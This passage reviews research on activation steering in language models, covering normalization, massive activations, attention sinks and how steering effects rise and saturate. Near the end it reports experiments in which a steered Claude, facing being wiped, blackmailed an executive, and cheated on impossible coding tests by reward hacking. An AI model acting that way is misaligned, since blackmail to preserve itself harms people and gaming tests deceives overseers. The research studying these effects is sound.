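The argument applies to each position separately, so steering only the last token should still give the same limit for the next prediction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this, and again a few tokens, many of them related to the concept, kept gaining probability as α grew. What happens at other positions is an inference. Their residual streams contain no αv, and attention receives only a normalized copy of the steered token, which approaches a fixed vector. The steered token's influence on them should therefore level off and the rest of the prompt should still matter, so an enormous push on one token in the middle of a prompt need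 not ruin the answer.

A feed-forward block outputs a sum Σ aᵢwᵢ, where aᵢ is the value of neuron i and wᵢ is a fixed vector. Jones notes that raising aᵢ by the same amount at every token is exactly the same as steering along wᵢ. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, he studied a neuron that averaged 0.27 on a set of short texts. Raising its value by 37.4, about 140 times that average, adds a vector only 12% as long as a typical activation. If the push continued without limit, the next-token scores should approach Norm(wᵢ)Wᵀ, but Jones tested only moderate strengths.

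**Extra normalization after blocks.** Some models also normalize the output of the attention and feed-forward blocks before adding it to the residual stream. *Gemma 2* (2024) describes this design, and *Peri-LN* (2025) lists OLMo 2 as another example. A vector added directly to the stream does not pass through this extra normalization, so the limit should stay the same. R(α) has a tighter bound in these models, since *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that their activations grow at most linearly with depth. Gemma 3 1B also normalizes block outputs, and its cross-entropy levelled off as predicted.

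Pushing a neuron should have a different result in these models, though this is an inference. The extra normalization would rescale the block's whole output, so the block would add a vector of limited length no matter how high the neuron's value. The neuron could make the contributions of other neurons in its block negligible, but not the information about the prompt already in the residual stream.

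The formula also fails for the original transformer design, which normalized the stream itself after each block. The next normalization would scale a huge vector back to an ordinary size, and the remaining layers would then process the result like any other activation. The prompt's influence could still fade, because the same step shrinks everything else in the stream, but the final scores would depend on what those layers compute.

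**Capped logits.** Gemma 2 replaces each final logit y with 30 · tanh(y/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. The cap comes after the final normalization, so it can't restore the prompt's influence on the output, and it leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. It makes the limiting distribution less extreme. For example, logits of 60 and 30 become 28.9 and 22.8, which makes the first token about 430 times as likely as the second, instead of ten trillion times. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment at large α.

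*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) measured the cap's effect at ordinary strengths. It used the geometry of a model's activations to predict how large an effect an internal intervention can have. The predictions were off by a median of 28% in Gemma 2, compared with 2.1% to 5.6% in models without a cap. Comparing Gemma 2 with and without its cap showed that the cap accounted for most, but not all, of the difference.

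## Why can models carry enormous activations of their own without breaking?

A large enough steering vector drowns out the prompt, yet language models produce far larger values by themselves and still write normal text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes these values systematically. It counts an entry of an activation vector as a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the median magnitude was about 0.2 and the largest was 2,622. Some values in Llama 2 70B exceed 15,000.

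Massive activations are very rare, and within a given model they always appear in the same places. A short sentence produces about 40,000 activations at each layer of Llama 2 7B, and at most four of them are massive. These are in channels 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B only the first token has them, while in Mixtral 8x7B they also occur on words such as "and" and "of".

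The values of these enormous activations hardly depend on the text. Across 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. It appears abruptly in the second of 32 layers and stays nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found the same stability in Qwen3-4B, where the length and direction of the affected activation barely changed across the middle layers or between tasks.

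### Removing four values can wreck a model

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appeared and let the rest of the model run as usual. In Llama 2 7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729. Setting the same number of median-sized entries to zero did no harm.

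Replacing each massive activation with its average over a separate sample of texts left Llama 2 7B's perplexity at 5.47 and changed its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The exact value therefore carries almost no information about the text, but later layers depend on it as they would on a constant built into the model. Zero is an abnormal value for these few entries, although it would be unremarkable for nearly any other.

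Not every model depends on its massive activations this much. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. Zeroing these activations raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to over 18,000 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B, and it made no difference in OPT-6.7B. They found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, although models whose activations rise abruptly, stay flat and fall abruptly tended to degrade more, with exceptions.

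Enormous activations also occur in newer architectures. Many recent models are hybrids, which replace most of their full attention layers with layers that need less computation and keep a memory of fixed size. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public hybrids with up to 397 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3.5, and found enormous activations just before the remaining full attention layers. In six smaller hybrids, deleting the four largest values before each of those layers reduced average accuracy by between 22% and 64% of its normal level.

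### How a spike forms and disappears

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced most spikes to one or two early feed-forward blocks. Such a block outputs a sum Σ aᵢwᵢ over its neurons, and in most current models each neuron's value is a product:

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ·x) × (uᵢ·x)

Here x is the normalized input, gᵢ and uᵢ are learned vectors, and SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). SiLU returns almost exactly z when z is large and positive, and almost zero when z is large and negative. If gᵢ and uᵢ point in nearly the same direction, the neuron roughly multiplies a number by itself. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found such pairs in the blocks that create spikes, together with unusually large output weights. They show that the output in spike channel k is approximately

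λₖ(s·x)² = λₖ · d · cos²θ

where s is a direction of length 1, called the trigger direction, θ is the angle between s and x, d is the number of channels and λₖ is a large constant. The right-hand side follows because normalization gives x a length of √d. With the 4,096 channels of Llama 2 7B, d·cos²θ is about 10 when the cosine is 0.05 and about 1,000 when it is 0.5. All spike channels share nearly the same trigger direction, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

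The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. This map turns almost any token towards the trigger direction. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first. Full stops and line breaks also turn towards the trigger direction, because several early attention heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

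Once a spike is in the residual stream, it stays there because later blocks only add to the stream, and their contributions to the spike channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block in the second layer creates the spike and the one in the second-to-last layer removes it. Without this cancellation, the spike would dominate the final normalization, and the scores computed at that token would hardly depend on anything else.

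### Normalization hides the size

The first token in Llama 2 7B has activations of 2,557 and −1,507 in its two spike channels and about 0.2 in a typical other channel. Its activation vector has a length of about 2,970. Without its learned scale, RMSNorm turns these three activations into 55, −32 and 0.004. If both spikes were twice as large, the next block would still receive 55 and −32 in those channels.

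Later layers therefore receive almost the same vector whatever the first token was. A huge steering vector has the same effect, but the model's own enormous activations affect only one or a few tokens, and the others keep their information about the prompt. Little information is lost at the first token because it has no earlier text to summarize.

In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how constant this vector is. In Llama 2 7B, the variance of its entries across inputs was around 0.0001, compared with around 1 for ordinary tokens. When they replaced the spike tokens' contribution with stored averages, mean accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks stayed at 62.44% and perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.48.

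The constant vector makes the token an attention sink, which draws a large share of attention regardless of the token's meaning. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to assign all of its weight even when no token is relevant. Chen, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary tokens' queries have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the sink's key, but a slightly negative one with each other's keys. The sink's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends mostly to the sink adds almost nothing to the output.

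Researchers still disagree about how much else the spikes do. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), for example, links them to a model's resistance to adversarial inputs.

### Growth with the square of one channel

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the spike one step further back, to a single channel in the input of the block that creates it. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is channel 894. In one sequence of five random tokens, its value was 8.8 on the first token, where every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. On the other four tokens, channel 894 stayed between about −0.8 and 1.0.

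They also prove how a gated feed-forward block responds when one input channel grows and the rest stay fixed. Call the channel's value t, and let Gᵢ and Uᵢ be the entries of gᵢ and uᵢ for that channel. As t becomes large, the two factors in neuron i approach Gᵢt and Uᵢt, except that SiLU suppresses the first if Gᵢ is negative. The output is then

FeedForward(x) = t²y* + o(t²), with y* = Σ GᵢUᵢwᵢ over the neurons with Gᵢ > 0

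where o(t²) is a remainder that grows more slowly than t². This holds for every input channel. Channel 894 is special because a single neuron, number 1417, accounts for almost all of y*, and that neuron writes mainly into the spike channels. In a running model normalization limits t, so the formula describes a trend that the model follows only part of the way.

Mao and colleagues tested the block on random vectors. It produced massive activations when they put the vector's largest value in channel 894, but not in channel 0 or 1742. When they made the largest value bigger by drawing the vectors from heavier-tailed distributions, the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. The other channels changed too, so the test confirms that the spike grows with the value in channel 894, but not that it grows as the square of that value.

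Mao and colleagues object to one step in the earlier explanation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues get a quadratic formula by treating SiLU as returning its input unchanged. Mao and colleagues compared the values before and after SiLU on first tokens in six models and found them approximately equal only in Llama 2 7B, where their cosine similarity was 0.97. In QwQ-32B it was 0.30, and SiLU shrank the vector to about an eighth of its length.

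The objection is sound for the block as a whole, but it may matter less for the spike, because the comparison covers thousands of neurons and only one to three produce most of the spike. If those few receive large positive inputs, SiLU does leave the inputs nearly unchanged. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) used the exact SiLU function to search for trigger directions in the language models underlying ten vision-language models. The directions they found matched those from the quadratic approximation with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 in every case.

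The approximation fails on the sign of the input, since a pure square would give the same spike for t and −t. Mao and colleagues overwrote channel 894 on the first token of ten sentences and measured the share of attention that token received in the next layer. When they set the channel to 25, almost three times its natural value, the share was 89%, the same as without any change. The spike should have been roughly eight times as large, but normalization would remove this difference in size before the attention layer. At −25, the massive activations disappeared and the share fell to about 46%. The share also stayed at 89% for values near zero, so other channels probably help trigger the spike, or a much smaller spike is enough to form an attention sink.

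### Training can produce larger spikes or almost none

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one setting at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Setting | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 33.8% | 10.4 |
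| Training loss only from position 1,024 onwards | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| Sandwich normalization | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| Element-wise squashing instead of normalization | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Attention gate for each channel | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

The largest activation differs by a factor of about 250 across these models, while perplexity only ranges from 9.8 to 10.4. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, evidently limits the spikes. Sandwich normalization also normalizes each block's output, as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 do. It cut the spike by 86%, slightly improved perplexity and left attention sinks about as common as before, so sinks do not depend on massive activations. Adding a gate that depends on the current activation and lets a head switch off its own output removed most of the sinks as well.

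These models learned without large spikes from the start, which is very different from deleting the spikes from a finished model. A model can work well with a peak activation of 500 or 12,000, but its later layers adapt to whichever activation pattern emerged during training.

Chance partly determines which channels carry these enormous activations. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds and found no overlap between their three largest sink channels. In the copy followed through training, the eventual top three had settled by about step 4,000 of 143,000. The paper also varied weight decay and found that the peak size was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the decay, so a quarter of the decay would double the peak.

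McClendon and colleagues explain why training tolerates such large activations. In the forward pass, normalization removes almost all the effect of an activation's extra size. In the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, the same normalization divides the gradient by the activation's size. Gradients flow back to the sink from the many later tokens that attend to it, so a large activation there reduces a gradient that could otherwise become very large.

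### Where enormous values do cause trouble

The 16-bit format float16 can't represent values above about 65,500. Owen and colleagues report that activations in Gemma 3 exceed this limit and become infinite, which makes the gradients invalid during fine-tuning. They therefore ran the models in 32-bit precision, where the models worked normally, so the failure came from the number format rather than from the function the models had learned.

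The overflow occurs even though Gemma 3 uses the sandwich normalization that kept the peak at 520 in the experiment above. Owen and colleagues attribute the overflow to very large values from the extra normalization layers. The design does not keep the learned scale of these layers small, so the limit they put on a block's output can be enormous.

Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, has a related problem. Four bits give 16 levels. If these had to cover the range from −2,600 to 2,600, they would be about 350 apart, and an ordinary value of 0.2 would be rounded to zero. Chen, Lee and colleagues simply rounded Llama 2 7B's weights, activations and stored attention vectors to four bits, with one fixed scale for each set of activations, and its perplexity rose from 5.47 to about 5,860. Rotating the activations first, a common way to spread large values over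 many channels, still left perplexity at 425. When they removed the spikes before rounding and inserted the spikes' stored effects in later layers, perplexity was 6.31.

Some models drift into unrelated text when asked to repeat a word many times. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that the repeated tokens become attention sinks. The first attention layer adds an average of vectors from the tokens it attends to. If nearly all of these vectors are identical, the average is what a token would get by attending only to itself, which normally happens only at the first token. The paper proves that, as the run of repeated tokens gets longer, the representation of its last token converges to that of the same token on its own.

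The neurons that create the first token's spike then fire on the repeated tokens too. This happened after about 450 repetitions in LLaMA 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B, although some words never triggered it. In Llama 2 7B, the neurons responsible were 7890 and 10411, which Mao and colleagues later also identified by a different method.

To test the explanation, Yona and colleagues held neuron 7890 at its second-token value for every token except the first. This stopped the spikes on repeated tokens, and the model went back to repeating the word in the examples they show. Accuracy on five standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

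Vision-language models turn an image into a sequence of extra tokens, and some of these can spike in the channels inherited from the underlying language model. Ngnawé and colleagues found such visual spikes in 10 of 25 models. Unlike the spike on the first text token, these change easily when the image is corrupted. In 12,000 tests of common corruptions, such as noise and changes in brightness, the corruption created a spike 3,152 times, removed one 476 times, and in many other cases moved it to a different part of the image.

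The answers were much more stable, with 73.5% to 96.5% of yes-or-no answers staying the same, depending on the model and the corruption. In one example, Ngnawé and colleagues changed each colour value in an image by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. This raised the largest value in the spike channels from 204 times the median to 19,628 times, and the model still answered "cheese". The spikes may matter more in some models than in others. Suppressing them barely changed the output of eight models, but Pixtral-12B kept the same caption for only 13% of images, compared with 63% when the researchers removed a random direction instead.

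### The same size in a different place

Whether an activation is abnormal therefore depends on where it occurs as well as on its size. A value of 2,557 is normal in one channel on Llama 2 7B's first token, because training adjusted the later layers with that value there. On repeated tokens, a spike of the usual size and direction disrupts the model because it occurs on hundreds of tokens that normally have none.

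Most steering vectors are much smaller than these spikes, but they also put values where the later layers were not trained to handle them. Their effect should differ greatly between tokens. The vector of length 50 in the earlier worked example was as long as an ordinary token's activation. In Llama 2 7B, it is less than 2% as long as the first token's activation once the spike has formed, so adding it after that point barely changes that token's normalized activation. The attention sink should therefore persist under many steering vectors that overwhelm the other tokens' activations.

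A vector added before the spike forms could have a much larger effect, because it can turn tokens towards or away from the trigger direction. A token's output in the spike channels grows with the square of its cosine with that direction, so raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.15 would make the output nine times as large.

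## How does the intended effect change as steering gets stronger?

The intended effect usually grows with steering strength over a middle range. Outside that range, the trend depends on what researchers measure. Very weak steering can leave a model's output almost unchanged. Under strong steering, the model's preference for a concept levels off, while most single words about the concept become less likely again. In many experiments, a judge's score for the finished text also falls.

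### Small changes to an activation often have little effect

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested how gradually a model's output changes as one activation is moved toward another. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was" followed by "very" or "in". After the first layer, they replaced the last token's activation A with A + t(B − A), where B came from the other prompt, and raised t from 0 to 1. The model's final activation barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. They call the regions where it barely moved stable regions. When the two prompts meant nearly the same thing, as with a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed roughly steadily.

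Training creates these regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, models with random weights showed almost no jump, and the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several model families, but not in Google's Gemma.

Heimersheim and Mendel (*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, 2024) rotated activations in random directions while keeping their length constant. GPT-2 Small's next-token probabilities stayed on a plateau, barely changing until the angle reached about 40°. Adding a vector at right angles to an activation turns it by arctan η, where η is the relative strength, so 40° corresponds to an η of about 0.84. When they started from a randomly generated activation instead of a real one, the output changed immediately. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE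 Latents in GPT-2*, 2024) found that activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features also lacked the plateaus found around real ones.

Normalization causes the saturation at very large strengths, but the plateaus have a different cause. In *Activation plateaus* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim found almost the same plateaus in a version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm as in the original. Holding the outputs of the original model's feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention outputs made little difference. The plateaus also got flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement.

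Steering directions are not random, so they might leave a plateau sooner than random ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models, including Gemma 2 9B. They rotated activations towards concepts such as gender, wealth or a programming language, and towards mixtures of two concepts. They then fitted an exponent p to the angles at which the plateaus ended. Once the model's sensitivity to each concept is accounted for, p is 2 if a mixture needs the same push as a pure concept to leave the plateau, and higher if a mixture needs more. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2.0 for random ones.

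This advantage is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go about 5% further than either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle (a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/p)). Heimersheim reported a related result for GPT-2 in 2024, but became less confident in it after *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim) introduced a better random baseline. To guard against the same problem, the 2026 study used a baseline made of differences between real activations, which also gave a p of about 2.

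Rotations of 20° to 30° were enough to change the text in the published examples. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", Gemma 2 9B normally described someone interested in moving to Austin. With a 30° rotation towards poverty, it described someone too poor to buy food. These angles correspond to an η of 0.36 to 0.58, but other researchers get large changes in behaviour at an η of 0.05 or less.

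Differences in set-up probably explain part of the gap. The plateau experiments change one token close to the model's input, whereas steering usually changes many tokens in a middle layer. That leaves fewer layers to flatten the effect. A long answer also involves hundreds of word choices, so small shifts in probability can add up. The plateaus therefore don't establish a minimum strength below which steering is harmless or useless.

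Increasing a feature that is already active may have less effect than the size of the increase suggests. Giglemiani and colleagues report that, in a 2024 experiment by Lindsey, removing a sparse autoencoder feature affected a model's performance significantly more than doubling the feature did.

### Most words about a concept peak while the concept keeps rising

For moderate steering strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove three results about a model much simpler than a transformer, with no attention, normalization or later layers. Each context has its own freely chosen vector h, and the next-token scores are Wh. The vocabulary is divided into concepts that share no words. Each context contains words from only one concept, and every word is more likely after a context from its own concept. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match the data exactly.

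The steering vector is the average h of contexts with the concept minus the average h of contexts without it. From these definitions, adding αv changes the probability p(z) of word z to

p_α(z) = p(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p(z′) e^{αM(z′)}

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. M(z) is the average of log p(z) over the contexts with the concept minus its average over those without, so it measures how closely the word is tied to the concept.

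A word gains probability as long as its M is above the current average of M across the model's predictions. But steering raises that average by moving probability to words with high M. Sooner or later the average overtakes every word except those with the highest M, and from then on the overtaken word loses probability. Suppose "ecstatic" has M = 2, "happy" has M = 1 and all other words have M = 0:

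| α | All other words | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% | 26% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 66% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 99.6% |

"Happy" peaks at α = 2.25 and then gives way to "ecstatic", while the total for joy keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. By Theorem 3.3, every word except those with the highest or lowest M has exactly one peak, which comes at a lower α for words outside the concept than for words within it. By Theorem 3.6, the total for the target concept always increases with α, following an S-shaped tanh function of a transformed α.

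The third result, Theorem 3.8, is about the cost. For small α, cross-entropy rises by approximately

½ V α²

where V is the variance of M among the words the model would predict, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy, and near a minimum a small step in any direction costs almost nothing. Doubling a small α therefore quadruples the cost.

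Real language models violate nearly all of these assumptions, but the main patterns still appeared in tests on eleven models. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 in all eleven. The probabilities of most words examined rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. The theory was less successful at predicting which words would dominate. The dominant words had the highest M when the researchers steered the final layer, but generally not when they steered a middle layer, whose output still passes through many layers that the simplified model leaves out.

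The researchers measured how often the concept appeared by sampling completions at each steering strength and having Gemma 3 12B label them. Most of the curves were S-shaped. Joy gave cleaner curves than lying, and steering an early layer caused most of the departures from the S shape. In some runs, punctuation became the most likely next token over a range of strengths, which interrupted the rise in the concept's frequency.

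The judge caused some of the irregularities. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the score rose early, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil. A stricter judging prompt, with examples of what shouldn't count, greatly reduced the early rise.

### Preference grows in a straight line, then flattens

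In the simplified model, the log of the ratio between two words' probabilities changes by M(z) − M(z′) with every unit of α, without limit. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured a similar quantity for complete answers in real models. For each question q they wrote two matching answers, A⁺ with the target concept and A⁻ with its opposite, for example a positive and a negative restaurant review. Their preference log-odds are

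log P(A⁺ | q) − log P(A⁻ | q)

A second quantity, the utility log-odds, tracks whether the model still gives any probability to answers that fit the task. With S = P(A⁺ | q) + P(A⁻ | q), it is

log [S / (1 − S)]

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The preference log-odds are then 0.69 and the utility log-odds are −3.5. If strong steering makes the model produce mostly nonsense, so that both answers become 1,000 times less likely, preference stays at 0.69 while utility falls to −10.4. Preference can therefore remain high in a model that no longer writes usable text. Separating the two measures assumes that damage to the model lowers both probabilities by the same factor. If steering harms one answer's wording more than the other's, the difference is counted as a change in preference.

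Xu and colleagues steered instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B (at layer 20) and Qwen2.5 7B (at layer 14), using questions on psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark. The preference log-odds typically grew almost linearly at small strengths, bent in a transitional range and then flattened. Utility was highest near zero, declined as steering got stronger in either direction and eventually stabilized. Changing the model's weights by different amounts, instead of adding a vector, produced curves of much the same shape.

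To describe the preference curve, Xu and colleagues multiply a straight line by a decay factor:

(am + c) · D(m) + b, with D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−k)

where m is the steering coefficient and the other letters are fitted constants. D stands for how well the later layers can still process the activation as it moves away from the activation manifold. For steering vectors, R² was between 0.93 and 0.99 for preference, and between 0.97 and 0.99 for a similar utility formula without the am term.

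These fits are good but provide little evidence for the explanation behind them. The constants m₀, L and k may differ between positive and negative m, which gives nine adjustable numbers for one smooth curve. The formula also allows three outcomes at large m. The curve flattens at a new level if k is exactly ½, returns to b if k is larger, and keeps growing if k is smaller. The formula therefore did not predict the flat stage that the researchers measured.

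Normalization could explain a flat stage more simply. As α grows, the next-token scores approach a limit, and so do the log-odds between any two fixed answers. The straight line resembles the simplified model without normalization, and a final normalization layer would add the flattening. Leaving the activation manifold could still bend the curve at smaller α.

The slope of the straight line depends on the steering vector's length as well as on α. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) replaced up to 40% of the examples behind a steering vector with random strings of characters. The vector's direction hardly changed, but it got shorter. This somewhat weakened the steering effect, measured as the difference in scores between two answer choices.

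### Linear gains against quadratic costs

If the benefit of steering grows in proportion to its strength and the cost with the square, weak steering should be a good bargain. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, prove a bound for each side. They score behaviour as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus that of a misaligned one, so B runs from −1 to 1. If B₀ is the score without steering and r the steering coefficient, then

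B ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

The constant λ converts r into a change in the last layer's activation, and Δ is the margin by which this change separates aligned from misaligned answers. With B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 0.5, the guaranteed score is −0.05 at r = 1, 0.60 at r = 2.5 and 0.96 at r = 5. The score rises roughly linearly in the middle and levels off near 1. The proof assumes that the change in the last layer separates the two kinds of answers for the question being asked, which is close to assuming that the steering vector works.

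To model helpfulness, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering adds random noise to the scores of the most likely answers to questions unrelated to the steering. Under this assumption, the probability of a correct answer has an upper bound that at first falls in proportion to the square of the steering strength r, then approaches zero as r becomes large. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely tokens considered. For T = 10, which they give as typical, that probability is 80%.

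An upper bound on helpfulness gives only the minimum loss of performance, so evidence that weak steering does little damage has to come from experiments. Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and its chat version towards them. In all four cases, a coefficient of 2.5 was enough to turn B from negative to positive. The probability of correct answers on the MMLU knowledge test fell roughly as a parabola as the coefficient increased, and had not fallen very far at 2.5.

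The measured gains also followed the tanh shape, with fitted values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3. Direct estimates of Δλ from the last layer were only 0.1 to 0.4. This gap is consistent with a lower bound, but it means the theory predicted the shape of the curve much better than its steepness.

### Judges often see the trait rise and then fall

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025; also appeared as *What Can We Actually Steer?*) found a different curve. Bas and Novak steered layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, pirate and public-figure personas, deception and formatting habits. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and separately for coherence and relevance. The trait score typically followed an inverted U, rising at small steering coefficients, peaking at low to moderate ones and then falling. A minority of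 behaviours, mostly formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering.

The inverted U is compatible with a preference that never falls, because a judge can give a high trait score only to text that expresses the trait. Suppose nonsense scores zero and steering affects the readable answers and their share as follows:

| Steering | Trait score of readable answers | Share readable | Average trait score |
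|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Weak | 50 | 95% | 48 |
| Moderate | 90 | 70% | 63 |
| Strong | 98 | 10% | 10 |

These numbers are invented, but Bas and Novak did find that coherence and relevance fell steadily towards zero as the coefficient grew. The formatting exceptions also fit this account, since double spacing is still visible in text that makes no sense. Scoring the trait only in answers that are still coherent would test the account directly.

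The same nonsense scores differently under other rules. The permissive judge that Taimeskhanov and colleagues used would still count a string of happy words as joy. Wolf and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if it did not fulfil a harmful request, so complete gibberish would count as perfectly aligned. As steering gets stronger, the same outputs could therefore score lower for a trait, the same for the presence of a concept and higher for harmlessness.

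The position of the peak also depends on how researchers built the vector. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that when vectors were made from more examples, both the best results and the collapse in quality came at higher coefficients. They attribute this to larger samples being more stable. However, the difference between positive and negative examples also shrank as the samples grew. If this made the vectors shorter, the same coefficient would have steered the model less strongly, which could explain at least part of the shift.

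The ranking of behaviours is less certain than the shape of the curve, because it differed between two tests. When the coefficient was varied, personas such as pirates reached some of the highest trait scores, and personality traits peaked lower. In the comparison of steering with prompting, personality traits averaged 90.8 and personas 67.1.

A study that compares only the two ends of the range can miss a peak. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts traits by how much a judge's score changes between steering coefficients of 0 and 2.5. A trait counts as steerable if it starts below 70 out of 100 and gains at least 10 points, with a rising trend in at least one layer. Some traits scored lower at 2.5 than without steering. Either the vector suppressed the trait throughout, or the trait rose first and then fell below its starting value by 2.5. The difference between the endpoints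 doesn't show which happened. Traits that start at 70 or more can gain at most 30 points, so a small increase is weak evidence of how far the underlying preference moved.

Forced choices avoid the problem of unreadable text, because the model only has to pick A or B. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities it preferred. They added emotion vectors half as long as a typical activation, only on the tokens that described certain activities. The bliss vector raised those activities' Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses, by 212 points on average, and the hostility vector lowered it by 303. With a 212-point gain, an activity would win about 77% of comparisons against one that was previously rated equal.

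### Behaviour can reverse while the text stays fluent

Incoherence does not explain every reversal. Another experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues used much smaller steering strengths. Claude played an AI assistant that learns from company emails that an executive may be about to wipe it and is having an affair. With a "desperate" vector at 5% of the typical activation length, the model blackmailed the executive in 72% of runs, compared with none at −5%.

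An "angry" vector had a less regular effect, with blackmail most common at a strength of about 2.5% and rarer above that. Transcripts suggest that extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. At 10%, the model revealed the affair to the entire company in a furious message, which meant it could no longer use the secret for blackmail. The message was readable and clearly angry, so the steering still produced anger.

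Reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by a trick instead of solving the task, showed no such reversal over the same range. Sofroniew and colleagues provoked it with programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As steering with the "desperate" vector went from −10% to +10%, the rate of reward hacking rose from about 5% to about 70%. On one task, adding up a list faster than Python allows, the model cheated in 30% of unsteered runs and in every run at +5%, so the rate for that task could not show any further increase in the model's inclination to cheat.

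## What does breakdown look like, and at what strength does it begin?

Breakdown ranges from a well-written summary with invented facts to a single token repeated until the answer reaches its length limit. It does not begin at any single strength. In two small Llama models, text became visibly incoherent as the added vector approached about half the length of a typical activation. Accuracy can fall at much lower strengths, where the text still reads well.

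### What failed answers look like

*Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* examines open-ended answers from Llama 3.1 8B under steering for seven behaviours. The steering vectors are differences between average activations. The paper sorts the failures into repetition collapse, where the model gets stuck in a loop, and truncation collapse, where the answer breaks off.

When Louapre steered the same model too strongly towards the Eiffel Tower, it wrote "E E E E E", probably because "E" is the first of the three tokens that make up "Eiffel" in this model. In the sea story that Wei and colleagues generated with Llama 3.2 3B, a passage about panic on deck ended with the word "sailors" repeated many times.

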